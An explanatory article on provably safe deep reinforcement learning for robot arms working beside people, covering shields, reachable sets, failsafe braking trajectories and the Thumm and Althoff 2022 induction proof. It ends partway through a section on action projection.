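# Provably safe deep reinforcement learning for robot arms that work near people

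## What a safety guarantee for a learned robot policy means

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to choose a robot's movements. Researchers have used it to make robot arms open doors, stack boxes and play table tennis. The training improves the arm's average performance but doesn't guarantee that any single movement will be safe, which is a serious problem when no safety fence separates the arm from people. Provably safe reinforcement learning tries to provide that guarantee. Researchers leave the network mostly unchanged and add a mechanism around it, with which they can prove that the robot will meet a stated safety condition under stated assumptions.

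In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) simulate a scene that illustrates the problem. An arm with six joints stands on a work table. A person walks up and works at the table with a wrench, following motion-capture recordings of a real person. In each attempt, the arm has to move from a resting posture to a new target posture, much as it would to fetch a part, and the person's head and hands are sometimes in the way.

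### How the arm learns

Five times a second the network receives the *state*: the positions and speeds of the joints, the target posture, the position of the arm's tip, and the positions of the person's wrists and head relative to that tip. It puts out an *action*, in this case a nearby posture for the joints to move towards, at most 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) away for each joint. The simulation then returns a *reward*, which is 0 if the arm has reached its target and −1 otherwise. The *policy* is the learned function that turns what the robot observes into its next action. Training adjusts the network so that the policy $\pi$ collects more reward on average:

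$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the episodes (attempts at the task) that the policy might go through, and most of the difficulty about safety comes from this averaging.

The learning program has to try actions to find out which are good, and this is called *exploration*. Thumm and Althoff had the arm move at random for the first 5,000 steps. At a fifth of a second per step, that is up to 17 minutes of random motion beside a person.

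### Why penalties and cost limits give no guarantee

The simplest remedy is to subtract points for every collision. Suppose the arm loses one point per step and 100 points per collision, and a detour around the person takes ten extra steps. Training will then favour the direct route if it leads to a collision less than one time in ten, because its average score is better. With a penalty of 10,000 points, that threshold falls to one in a thousand. It never reaches zero, and where every route carries some risk, a large enough penalty makes it best to leave the arm folded up. In Thumm and Althoff's simulation, the arm without a safety mechanism hit the person in roughly 20% of episodes. In a second experiment they put the person on the shortest path, and the arm still collided in about 25% of episodes in the second half of training. They report that a high penalty did not help either, but give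 no figures.

Constrained reinforcement learning separates the two concerns. The programmer defines a cost $C$ next to the reward, say 1 for every step in which the arm touches the person, and training maximises the reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the algorithm that later work treats as the standard baseline. Its motivating example was an industrial arm that learns to assemble a product and might harm people working nearby.

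The limit still applies to an average. An expected cost of 0.01 can mean a light touch with a cost of 1 in one episode out of a hundred, or an injury with a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten thousand. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) makes the same criticism of the field's usual safety measure. It shows two paths with similar total cost, one that stays in the forbidden zone for eight steps in a row and another that stays there for at most three in a row. The usual measure does not distinguish them. A survey of robot manipulation, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), still describes the guarantees of such methods as typically expectation-based, with violations possible in individual states during learning.

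The method also needs violations to learn from. The program estimates the expected cost from sampled episodes, and if the arm never touches anyone in those episodes, the estimate gives no information about how to avoid contact. Eckel and colleagues mention that some of these algorithms train less reliably when violations are rare, as they should be near a person. In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), constrained policy optimization took about 1.5 million training steps to get within its limit on a set of simulated tasks. The limit was a cost of 25 per episode, so a policy could comply and still incur some cost in every episode.

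Achiam and colleagues did prove something about each update of the policy. The expected cost of the next policy obeys

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2h}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $h$ limits how far one update may change the policy, and $\epsilon$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's next action shifts the expected cost. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $h=0.01$, the values that Eckel and colleagues used when they ran this algorithm, the second term comes to about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. Real overshoots are probably far smaller, since the bound covers the worst case. But nobody could base a claim about a person's safety on a bound that loose, and the practical program only approximates the update in the theorem.

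Policies trained this way can still behave well. The 2026 paper *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* reports that a legged robot with an arm never violated a hard constraint in 5,000 test episodes, though it exceeded a softer limit on its base velocity 11.58% of the time. This is evidence that the true rate of hard-constraint violations is below about 0.06% per episode, with 95% confidence, provided that future episodes resemble the tests. That condition fails if a person reaches across the table in a way the tests did not include.

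Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, with high probability, every policy during training stays within a calculable margin of its safety limit. The guarantee requires a lot of sampling. To estimate the probability of a collision to within one percentage point, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a larger error at each update, their formula requires at least 166,000 episodes per update. A further requirement grows with the number of parameters in the policy. The chance of a larger error also accumulates across updates, so over 100 updates confidence in the guarantee drops to 90%. They ran experiments with a humanoid robot and a small drone, and acknowledge that these did not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

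Nobody has verified the trained network itself. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out that even a policy trained on a correct reward can fail in states unlike those in its training. Methods for verifying a finished policy exist, but Krasowski and colleagues leave them out of their survey because they want safety to hold during training too, and these methods can only be used after the arm has done its exploring.

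### Hard and probabilistic guarantees

A *hard guarantee* is a proof that the robot never violates a safety condition as long as the stated assumptions hold. Let $\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}$ be the set of states that satisfy the condition. Let $w$ stand for everything outside the designers' control, such as the person's movements and the errors of the sensors, and let $\mathcal{W}$ contain every such course of events that the assumptions allow. Then the guarantee is

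$$\forall\, w\in\mathcal{W},\ \forall\, t\ge 0:\quad s_t\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}$$

No average or probability appears in it. A *probabilistic guarantee* is a proof that the chance of violating the condition stays below a stated number $\delta$, again under stated assumptions. Mestres and colleagues write it for a whole episode of $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\bigcap_{t=0}^{T}\{s_t\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}\}\Big)\ge 1-\delta$$

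The intersection sign means that the robot has to be in a safe state at every step, so one bad step spoils the episode.

A limit on the probability of a violation differs from a limit on expected cost. If the cost is the number $N$ of unsafe steps in an episode, then $\mathbb{P}(N\ge 1)\le\mathbb{E}[N]$, so a proof that the expected number is at most 0.001 also proves that an episode is free of violations with probability at least 0.999. A limit of 25 on the expected number gives no useful bound on the probability, because 25 is greater than 1. A low probability of violation also doesn't guarantee an equally low expected number of unsafe steps. An arm that pins someone for 100 steps in one of every 1,000 episodes, and is otherwise safe, has a violation probability of 0.001 but an expected number of 0.1.

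A probabilistic guarantee also needs a stated time limit, because even a very improbable event becomes practically certain given enough time. For this reason, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) usually states such guarantees for a finite number of steps. If an arm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one hit in a thousand episodes is 63%.

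Researchers disagree about which kind of guarantee is appropriate. Thumm and Althoff consider even a very low chance of collision often unacceptable around people. Koenighofer and colleagues argue that absolute safety can be unattainable when other parties behave very irregularly or sensors sometimes fail, and that always planning for the worst case may leave a machine unable to do anything useful. The disagreement is partly about whether one can put firm bounds on what might go wrong. A designer who can bound a sensor's error can include that bound in $\mathcal{W}$, but one who knows only how often the sensor fails has to work with probabilities.

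### The condition, the model and the mechanism

Guarantees of either kind have three parts: a safety condition, a model of the person and the robot, and a mechanism that enforces the condition. A flaw in any of them can leave the person unprotected. A perfectly enforced condition may still allow the robot to hurt someone, and a good condition with a good mechanism fails if people move faster than the model assumes.

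For arms near people the condition usually comes from industrial practice, which has two main modes. Under *speed and separation monitoring* the robot must have stopped before a person can touch it:

$$\text{contact at time } t\ \Rightarrow\ \text{robot speed at time } t = 0$$

The robot does not violate this condition if a person walks into the stationary arm. Krasowski and colleagues describe this as a common way to weaken the definition of safety in practice, by excluding violations that other parties cause and the robot cannot avoid.

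*Power and force limiting* allows contact with a moving robot if its force, pressure or energy stays below set limits. For force the condition reads

$$\text{contact with body part } b \text{ at time } t\ \Rightarrow\ F(t)\le F_{\max}(b)$$

Limits on energy work in a similar way. A moving arm's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey of tasks that depend on sustained contact, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) propose that a practical definition of safety cover the size of the force, how fast it rises and the impulse it delivers, because a short peak at first touch and a steady push do harm in different ways. They name ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 as the standards that set acceptable limits for robots working with people.

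The choice of mode matters a good deal for learning. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot has to stop whenever the person could reach it, which in shared work may be most of the time. Under power and force limiting, it can keep moving slowly, but the designers have to model what a collision does to a body, which is harder than modeling whether one occurs.

### Reachable sets

To enforce either condition, a computer has to calculate where the person might be a moment from now. It cannot predict the person's exact position, so it computes a *reachable set*, which contains all states that the person or robot could get into within a given time. In practice, the computed set may include other states too. The region of space that a body part or robot link could occupy within that time is its *reachable occupancy*.

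Take the person's wrist. Thumm and Althoff assume that no joint of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second, a figure from an industrial standard on approach speeds. Suppose the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop. Then the wrist can be at most 0.4 metres from where it is now by the time the arm stands still. In the simplest version the reachable occupancy is a ball around the measured position $p$:

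$$\Gamma=\{x:\ \lVert x-p\rVert\le v_{\max}\,\tau+e+r\}$$

with the maximum speed $v_{\max}$, the stopping time $\tau$, the largest measurement error $e$, and the radius $r$ of the wrist itself. The computer makes a similar set for every link of the arm along its planned motion and checks whether any two of the sets overlap.

An over-large set is still safe. Let $H$ and $R$ be the regions that the person and the robot could really occupy, and let $\hat H\supseteq H$ and $\hat R\supseteq R$ be the computed regions. If $\hat H$ and $\hat R$ do not overlap, then neither do $H$ and $R$. The only error an over-large set can cause is that the computer rejects a harmless motion. Too many such rejections make the arm useless, and a set that filled the room would keep it from ever moving.

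The argument fails if the set is too small. If the designers had assumed a top hand speed of 1 metre per second, the ball would extend only 0.2 metres before the allowances for error and wrist size. A hand moving at 1.8 metres per second covers 0.36 metres in the same time, so it can end up in space that the computer has found free and the arm is moving through. The proof would still be mathematically correct, but its premise would be false. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require the model to be *conformant*, meaning that it covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, and they say that provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable where no such model is available.

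### The shield

A *shield* is a component between policy and robot that checks each action and overrides those it cannot verify as safe. In the notation of Krasowski and colleagues, a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$ equals 1 if the check verifies action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 if it does not. The robot executes

$$a_{\text{exec}}=\begin{cases}a & \text{if }\varphi(s,a)=1\\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

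where $\psi(s)$ is a replacement that the shield has already verified. For an arm, $\psi$ is typically a *failsafe trajectory*: a verified motion, usually braking, that ends in a state regarded as safe. (Other designs shift the action to the nearest safe one or offer the policy only safe actions from the start, and control barrier functions correct commands continuously.)

$\varphi(s,a)$ equals 1 only if every state that could follow is safe and leaves at least one verified action available. The second condition is needed because a moving arm cannot stop at once, so it could avoid a collision in the next instant and still be unable to avoid a later one. The proof that the arm always has a safe option is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. When it is in a state with a verified way to stop, the shield accepts a new action only if the arm will still have a verified way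 to stop afterwards. If the check fails, the arm brakes along the trajectory that passed the previous check.

This argument hardly depends on the policy. The induction covers any action, so it holds for a well-trained network, a badly trained one, and the random movements of the first 5,000 steps. This is why an engineer can put an unverified network on a robot. The proof only has to cover a model of motion and a geometric check, both of which people can inspect, and not the network's weights. The argument is the same for larger networks. According to Zhang and colleagues, a layer below the model is still responsible for the safety of physical contact, even when the model turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot motions.

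The shield has to stay in place after training because the arm may never have encountered the consequences of bad actions, and its final policy may still produce them. The shield also cannot correct errors in its inputs. Koenighofer and colleagues give the example of a shield that reliably keeps a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

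Shields were first developed in computer science to correct the output of ordinary control programs while they run. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied them to learning systems in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They described the world as a finite set of states, treated safety as a game against the environment, and computed in advance which actions leave the environment no way to force a violation. For a robot on a 9-by-9 grid with walls and bombs, a desktop computer produced the shield in two seconds.

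Alshiekh and colleagues let the environment do anything its finite description permits, so Thumm and Althoff are a little unfair to them in objecting that grid-world methods rely on a deterministic environment. The number of states is a harder obstacle to using these methods on an arm. Dividing the range of each of the arm's six joints into 100 positions gives $10^{12}$ postures, and adding 100 speeds per joint gives $10^{24}$ states, not counting the person's. Koenighofer and colleagues estimate that current methods can handle billions of states, or around $10^{9}$. Timing is also a problem, because an arm and the person near it keep moving between checks and while the arm brakes, whereas a robot on a grid moves one square and waits. Researchers who work on arms therefore don't use a complete table of states. Their programs run while the arm is moving and compute only what could happen before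 it can come to a stop.

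## The 2022 shield that stops the arm before contact

Thumm and Althoff built a shield of this kind in 2022 for the simulated arm and worker described earlier. It stops the arm completely before the person can touch it. They called the result the first provably safe control of a robot arm by deep reinforcement learning in human environments.

Earlier methods had covered parts of the problem. OptLayer, from 2018, replaced a learned arm's unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones. Its proof held only if a numerical optimiser found an exact solution in time, and its constraints could not easily represent a moving person. The reachability-based trajectory safeguard replanned a robot's path when it predicted a collision, but only around stationary obstacles. A method for motorway driving handled moving traffic, but its policy chose from a short list of manoeuvres, whereas an arm can turn each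 joint by any amount.

The shield's motion planner comes from *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory*, where Beckert, Pereira and Althoff (2017) wrote it for an arm that follows a pre-programmed path. Thumm and Althoff kept its checking and braking method, but replaced the programmed path with the output of a network that was still learning.

### From a joint goal to a checked movement

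The policy puts out a new joint goal every 200 milliseconds, or sooner if the arm has already arrived. The shield checks the arm's motion every 4 milliseconds, so a single action goes through up to 50 checks. Each check has four steps:

1. A planner supplies the intended trajectory, which leads from the arm's present motion to the joint goal. It keeps each joint below 2 rad/s, with an acceleration of at most 2 rad/s² and a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of at most 15 rad/s³. These limits are gentle on the joints.
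2. The shield takes the next 4 milliseconds of that trajectory and appends a failsafe trajectory that brakes the arm to a standstill. For braking it allows 10 rad/s² and 400 rad/s³, the physical limits that the manufacturer gives.
3. It computes the space that the arm will sweep through and the space that the person could reach, up to the moment when the arm stands still.
4. If the two do not overlap, the arm executes the 4 milliseconds of intended motion. If they do, it follows the last failsafe trajectory that passed the check.

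Every intended trajectory ends at rest, so with small joint goals the arm would stop after each action. Thumm and Althoff avoided this by letting the policy choose goals up to 0.4 radians away, as far as a joint could turn in 200 milliseconds at top speed. A new goal can then arrive while the arm is still moving. If a goal would make the arm hit the table, the program draws random goals until it finds one that doesn't.

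The failsafe trajectory is path-consistent, meaning that the arm slows down along the planned path without leaving it. Beckert and colleagues describe the path as a curve $\xi(s)$ that gives one posture of the arm for each value of $s$. In normal motion $s$ advances with the clock, so $\dot s=1$. To brake, the planner lowers $\dot s$ to 0, and the arm passes through the same postures more and more slowly until it stops partway. To resume, the planner raises $\dot s$ to 1 again. The joints' acceleration is

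$$\ddot q=\xi''(s)\,\dot s^2+\xi'(s)\,\ddot s$$

The first term is the acceleration the arm needs to follow a bend in the path. Only the rest of the 10 rad/s² is available for braking, so the arm may take longer to stop on a curved path than on a straight one.

The arm may not visibly stop after a failed check. The shield repeats the check 4 milliseconds later, and the jerk limit means a joint that was moving steadily can slow by only about 0.003 rad/s in that time. If the person has moved away by then, the arm speeds up again, and an observer would probably notice nothing.

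### Enclosing the person and the arm in capsules

Testing detailed body shapes for overlap 250 times a second would take too much computing. The shield therefore encloses both the arm and the person in capsules. A capsule is a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end, or in other words all the points within a distance $r$ of a line segment $\ell$. Two capsules touch or overlap exactly when

$$\operatorname{dist}(\ell_1,\ell_2)\le r_1+r_2$$

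so each test comes down to the shortest distance between two line segments. For every link of the arm, the shield computes capsules that enclose the link's whole movement until standstill. For every body part it computes a capsule that grows with the time the arm needs to stop.

Part of the code comes from an open-source tool that Schepp, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *SaRA*, present as a way of computing where a person could be. SaRA offers three models of human movement. The simplest for a single joint uses only a top speed, like the growing ball around the wrist described earlier. Another also uses the joint's measured velocity $\dot y$ and a maximum acceleration. It places the joint at time $t$ in a ball with

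$$\text{centre } y+\dot y\,t,\qquad \text{radius } \delta_y+\delta_{\dot y}\,t+\tfrac12 a_{\max}t^2$$

where $\delta_y$ and $\delta_{\dot y}$ are the largest errors in the measured position and velocity. The advantage is easiest to see when a hand is moving away from the robot. The speed model has to assume that the hand could reverse at once and come back at 2 metres per second, while the acceleration model takes into account that reversing takes time. But the second ball grows with the square of the time. With SaRA's figure of 50 m/s² for the hand, and leaving out the measurement errors, it is the smaller of the two only for the first 0.08 seconds. The remaining model draws a single large ball for each arm and leg, big enough to contain the limb at full stretch.

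The person's true position lies inside all three sets, so the arm is safe if it stays outside at least one of them. In the most demanding of Schepp and colleagues' tests, computing all three sets and checking them against the arm took 22 microseconds on average and at most 98. A complete verification step in the 2022 shield, which also plans the braking, took half a millisecond on average on a laptop. Thumm and Althoff don't report the longest time. On a real arm, a late result need not endanger anyone if the program treats it as a failed check and brakes.

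Schepp and colleagues also tried the tool on a real six-joint arm that moved along a pre-planned path while cameras tracked a person nearby. The person approached slowly, punched towards the arm's tip, aimed a headbutt at it, and picked up a box and set it down beside the robot. The arm stopped before contact every time, and the tracked markers always stayed within the computed sets. In an earlier user study of the same verification idea, Althoff, Giusti and colleagues (2019) found that robots stood idle 36% less than under the safety standards of the time. Neither test involved a learned policy. Thumm and Althoff ran their 2022 reinforcement learning experiments entirely in simulation and left tests on real robots for later.

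### The proof by induction

For the proof, Beckert and colleagues state the rule of speed and separation monitoring in terms of reachable occupancies. At every moment, either the arm's space $R(t)$ is clear of the space $\Gamma(t)$ that the person could occupy, or the arm is standing still:

$$\forall t:\quad R(t)\cap\Gamma(t)=\emptyset\ \ \lor\ \ \dot q(t)=0$$

The previous section left out the time the check takes on a real machine. The arm keeps moving while the computer runs it, so the planner works one step ahead.

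Let $t_0,t_1,t_2,\dots$ be the moments, 4 milliseconds apart, at which the arm can switch plans. A plan is *verified* if it meets the condition above at every moment until the arm stands still, for every movement of the person the assumptions allow. The claim is that at each $t_k$ the arm has a verified plan that starts from its current state.

**Start.** At $t_0$ the arm is at rest. The plan "stay where you are" satisfies the condition because the speed is zero.

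**Step.** Suppose the arm has a verified plan at $t_k$, which it follows until $t_{k+1}$. Meanwhile, the shield checks a candidate for the next plan, which consists of the intended motion from $t_{k+1}$ to $t_{k+2}$ and a braking trajectory to standstill from $t_{k+2}$ onwards. If the candidate passes, the arm adopts it at $t_{k+1}$. If it fails, the arm continues with the rest of the old plan, which is still verified because the earlier check covered the whole plan up to standstill. In both cases the arm has a verified plan at $t_{k+1}$, so the claim holds there.

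The arm moves only along verified plans, so the condition always holds. If no further candidate plan passes verification, the arm finishes its current plan and comes to rest, where it can wait as long as necessary.

The computer never checks further ahead than one braking manoeuvre, but the guarantee has no time limit. The arm also needs no new information to brake safely. When the shield approved the old plan, it allowed for everything the person could do until the arm stopped, so the plan remains valid even if the cameras then fail.

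The proof requires that people move no faster than 2 metres per second, that sensor error stays within a set bound, and that the arm can brake as hard as the manufacturer states. Thumm and Althoff also assume that the arm follows its planned trajectory exactly. No real arm does, and they cite earlier work that shows how to add a margin for the deviation. In their simulation the program was given the person's position, so the experiments did not test the sensing.

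*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) still uses the same induction. It starts from a stopped robot and appends a failsafe trajectory to each step, but it replaces the fixed maximum speed assumed for people with a statistical prediction of their movement.

### How much room the arm needs

Thumm and Althoff don't state how close a person can come before the arm has to brake, but one can work it out roughly from their limits. All the distances that follow are arithmetic and not measurements. Suppose that a joint is turning at its top speed of 2 rad/s. The brakes can't act at full strength immediately. Under the jerk limit it takes 0.025 seconds to build up the deceleration of 10 rad/s², and just as long to ease it off at the end. The total stopping time for speed $v$, deceleration $a$ and jerk $j$ is

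$$T=\frac{v}{a}+\frac{a}{j}=\frac{2}{10}+\frac{10}{400}=0.225\ \text{s}$$

A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 0.45 metres in that time. The arm's average speed while braking is half its initial speed, so the joint turns another 0.225 radians, or about 13 degrees. A point on the arm 0.7 metres from the joint then travels about 0.16 metres. If the hand and this point are heading straight for each other, they close a gap of 0.61 metres before the arm stops. With several joints turning in the same direction, the arm would travel farther.

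The shield needs more room than that. Its measurement of the person would be two check intervals old when braking began, which adds almost 3 centimetres. SaRA's settings also put a ball with a radius of 0.205 metres around the wrist to cover the whole hand. These additions, plus a few millimetres for sensor error, bring the required distance between the wrist and the arm to about 0.84 metres.

The arm can come much closer if it moves slowly:

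| Joint speed | Time to stop | Hand travels | Arm travels, 0.7 m from the joint | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rad/s | 0.225 s | 0.45 m | 0.16 m | 0.61 m |
| 1 rad/s | 0.125 s | 0.25 m | 0.04 m | 0.29 m |
| 0.5 rad/s | 0.075 s | 0.15 m | 0.01 m | 0.16 m |

In the experiments, the joints probably never reached 2 rad/s. An intended trajectory has to stop at a goal no more than 0.4 radians away, and a joint turning faster than about 1.1 rad/s couldn't stop within that distance under the gentle limits for normal motion. At 1.1 rad/s, emergency braking takes about 0.14 seconds, and the hand covers about 0.27 metres.

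The same sums explain why the shield checks so often. If it checked only once per action, each check would have to cover 200 milliseconds of motion as well as the braking. A hand could move 0.85 metres in that time, before counting the arm's own movement, so the shield would have to reject many harmless actions. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023), a later collection of simulated tasks in which arms work with people, gives this reason for checking during the action.

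Real braking can take longer. The arm that Schepp and colleagues tested took 0.187 seconds to stop on average and 0.528 seconds at most. In 0.528 seconds, a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers more than a metre. Bends in the path may explain part of the difference, and that arm may also have had different limits. Their program used the braking time for the arm's current motion rather than the longest possible braking time, so the arm had to keep the larger distance only when its current motion would take longer to stop.

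### Training with and without the shield

The policy learned by *soft actor-critic*, a standard algorithm that trains two kinds of network together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from an action. "Soft" refers to a bonus for staying unpredictable:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\,\big]$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is large when the policy spreads its choices over many actions, and $\alpha$, here 0.2, sets its weight. This entropy bonus keeps the arm from settling too early on the first route that works. The networks were small, with three hidden layers of 64 units each.

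The arm earned −1 at every step until it reached its target, so most early attempts gave the program nothing to learn from. *Hindsight experience replay* gets round this by changing the goal afterwards. If the arm was supposed to reach posture A but ended up in posture B, the program can still learn from the attempt how to reach B. The program therefore stores each step once with its original goal and up to four more times with a posture that the arm reached later in the same attempt as the goal, recalculating the reward each time.

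Thumm and Althoff took the person's movements from a single clip in Carnegie Mellon University's motion-capture database. In each episode they shifted the person by up to 20 centimetres in each horizontal direction and started the clip up to a second later. An episode lasted at most 100 actions, or 20 seconds. Training ran for 6,000 episodes, or at most 600,000 actions and about 33 hours of simulated time. The simulation ran about five times faster than real time.

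In the first experiment, the target was a random posture, which the person might be blocking. The unshielded arm had a collision rate of about 20%, while the shielded arm never collided dangerously. By the end of training, both reached the target in about 65% of episodes, though the unshielded arm learned slightly faster. About 10% of the shielded arm's episodes failed because the person walked into it while it was stopped, and about 25% because time ran out. Thumm and Althoff checked the failures by hand and found that the person was in the way in most of them.

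The equal success rates suggest that the shield did little to hinder the arm in the end, but random targets are a weak test of this. If the person is standing where the arm has to go, the arm cannot reach its target safely with or without the shield, so the 65% reflects the choice of targets as well as the skill of the policy. Taken alone, 6,000 episodes without a dangerous collision are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.05% per episode, with 95% confidence, and only for this one clip. The safety claim rests on the proof, and the experiment mainly shows that the program carried out the proof's steps without a gross mistake.

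In the second experiment, the person stood on the shortest path to the target but never blocked the target. To succeed, the arm had to go around the person or wait for them to leave. The unshielded arm collided in almost every episode during the first half of training. It later hit the person less often but still did not learn to reach the target. The shielded arm learned to move around the person and reach the target.

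Thumm and Althoff attribute the improvement to the shield preventing collisions that would have ended the episode. An unshielded arm that always hits the person halfway never experiences the second half of the route, and changing the goals afterwards can only teach it to reach postures on the near side of the person. A shielded arm stops, waits and continues. At least part of the advantage therefore comes from the simulation's rule that a collision ends the episode. Thumm and Althoff did not test an unshielded arm whose episode continued after a collision, so the size of that part is unknown.

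The scoring may also have hindered the unshielded arm's training. If the arm hits the person after ten actions, it loses 10 points, and if it spends all 100 actions trying to get round the person, it loses 100 (before discounting). A quick collision can therefore score better than a long attempt that avoids the person but fails. Thumm and Althoff considered a separate penalty for collisions unnecessary because a collision ends the episode anyway. They tried the large penalty mentioned earlier and also let the unshielded policy act 50 and 250 times a second, but neither change improved the training.

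### Is a stopped robot safe?

In the first experiment, about one shielded episode in ten still ended with the person and the arm touching. Thumm and Althoff call these contacts *safe collisions*. The shield had stopped the arm because the person could have reached it, and the recorded person then kept walking and bumped into it. The safety condition allows this kind of contact with a stopped arm.

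There are good reasons to accept this condition. Thumm and Althoff take it from ISO 10218-1, and *Human-Robot Gym* calls a complete stop an "invariably safe state". A stationary arm can't strike anyone or close on a hand, and the person's own movement determines how hard the contact is. The arm also can't restart while someone is touching it, because the spaces of the person and the arm overlap from the first instant, so every check fails.

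A stopped arm can still hurt someone who moves into it quickly. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), which analyses the safety of a learned robot system in a factory, uses an energy limit of 0.49 joules for a robot's contact with a hand. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, an illustrative value, carries 1.2 joules at 2 metres per second. The comparison is rough because the limit was meant for moving robots, but it shows that the speeds in the proof are not negligible. People face the same risk from a table edge or an open cupboard door, so perhaps a stopped robot should count as no worse. However, an arm holding a knife or a hot part is more dangerous than a table edge, even when stopped. The simulated arm held nothing, so a designer adding a tool would have to reconsider whether standing still is enough.

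Beckert and colleagues saw a different problem in 2017. An arm that has to stop before every conceivable contact may be unable to move at all when someone works close to it. They therefore required the arm to stand still before contact only if the person moved no faster than 1.6 metres per second, the upper-body speed they took from an industrial standard. For faster movements, they required only that every point on the arm be below a preset speed at the moment of contact, which gave some protection when a person did something unexpected.

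The 2022 shield has only the first condition, with the assumed hand speed raised from 1.6 to 2 metres per second. The arm therefore keeps a greater distance, and the guarantee covers more movements. But if a hand moves faster than 2 metres per second, the proof no longer covers the arm's speed at contact, so the arm might still be moving quite fast.

An arm that always stops before a person can touch it also can't do tasks that require contact, such as handing over a cup. Thumm and colleagues found the rule too restrictive for handovers in *Human-Robot Gym* and added a mode in which the arm slows to 5 millimetres per second before contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) allowed contact at any speed that keeps the arm's energy below pain and injury limits.

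### A person who never reacts

The person in the 2022 simulation was a recording, so he did not react to the arm by slowing down, stepping around it or pushing it away. The proof still holds, because it covers every human movement up to 2 metres per second, but the lack of reactions affects the success rates and the number of safe collisions. A real worker would usually walk around a stopped arm, so the 10% figure may be too high. However, they might also reach or lean towards the arm to see why it had stopped, and the shield would then keep it still for longer than in the simulation.

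A policy trained on a single clip could also memorize the recording. If the person always leaves the table at about the same time, the policy can learn when to wait without learning anything about people. The random shifts of 20 centimetres and one second make this harder but don't rule it out. Thumm and Althoff listed training on a more complex set of movements among their next goals.

*Human-Robot Gym* tests whether a policy generalises to human movements it has not seen, using a task in which a person and an arm lift an object together. The arm trained on seven of nine recordings of people and was tested on the other two. The experiment used five different splits of the recordings, with five training runs on each. The arm did only slightly worse with the unseen movements, and its average reward stayed within the range of uncertainty for the familiar ones. This suggests that a policy can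 generalise from a handful of recordings to others of the same task.

Recordings are harder to use when the person has to wait for the robot, for example to receive an object. If the simulation pauses the recording, the person freezes unnaturally, and if it repeats a short piece, the person jumps at each repetition. Thumm and colleagues instead play the recording forward and backward at varying speeds until the robot has done its part. The simulated person then waits more naturally, but still responds only to the robot completing that part of the task, not to the arm's speed or distance.

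## How correcting unsafe actions affects learning

The 2022 shield can override any action the network selects. This causes problems in training because the learning algorithm normally treats the policy's selected action as the one the robot carried out. If the network selects a quick reach and the arm brakes instead, the program can store the outcome as a result of either reaching or braking, and the policy learns something different in each case.

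Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of correcting an action and four ways of recording the correction. To see how they differ, suppose an arm can move its tip in a straight line, up to 10 centimetres towards a part (+10) or away from it (−10). A person's hand is close to the part, so the shield can verify any retreat, but only advances of up to 4 centimetres. The reward is one point per centimetre moved towards the part, and the episode ends after one action. The policy selects +10.

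### Replacement, projection and masking

All three methods of correction use the set of actions that the shield can verify in the current state:

$$\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)=\{a:\varphi(s,a)=1\}$$

In the example this set runs from −10 to 4. The methods differ in how much of it the computer has to know.

*Action replacement* swaps a rejected action for one that need not resemble it. The substitute is either a prepared failsafe action, such as braking, or a random draw from the verified set:

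$$\psi_{\text{failsafe}}(s)=a_{\text{brake}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\psi_{\text{sample}}(s)\sim\text{Uniform}\big(\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)\big)$$

Braking keeps the tip in place, while randomly sampled actions move it 3 centimetres backwards on average. For the failsafe version, the computer only has to check the proposed action and keep one safe alternative ready. For sampling, it needs the whole verified set, or at least a way to draw from it. Krasowski and colleagues consider the failsafe version the only feasible one when time is short and the situation is complicated. The 2022 shield uses the failsafe version.

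*Action projection* executes the verified action that is closest to the proposed one:

$$a^{\varphi}=\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \operatorname{dist}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\varphi(s,\hat a)=1$$

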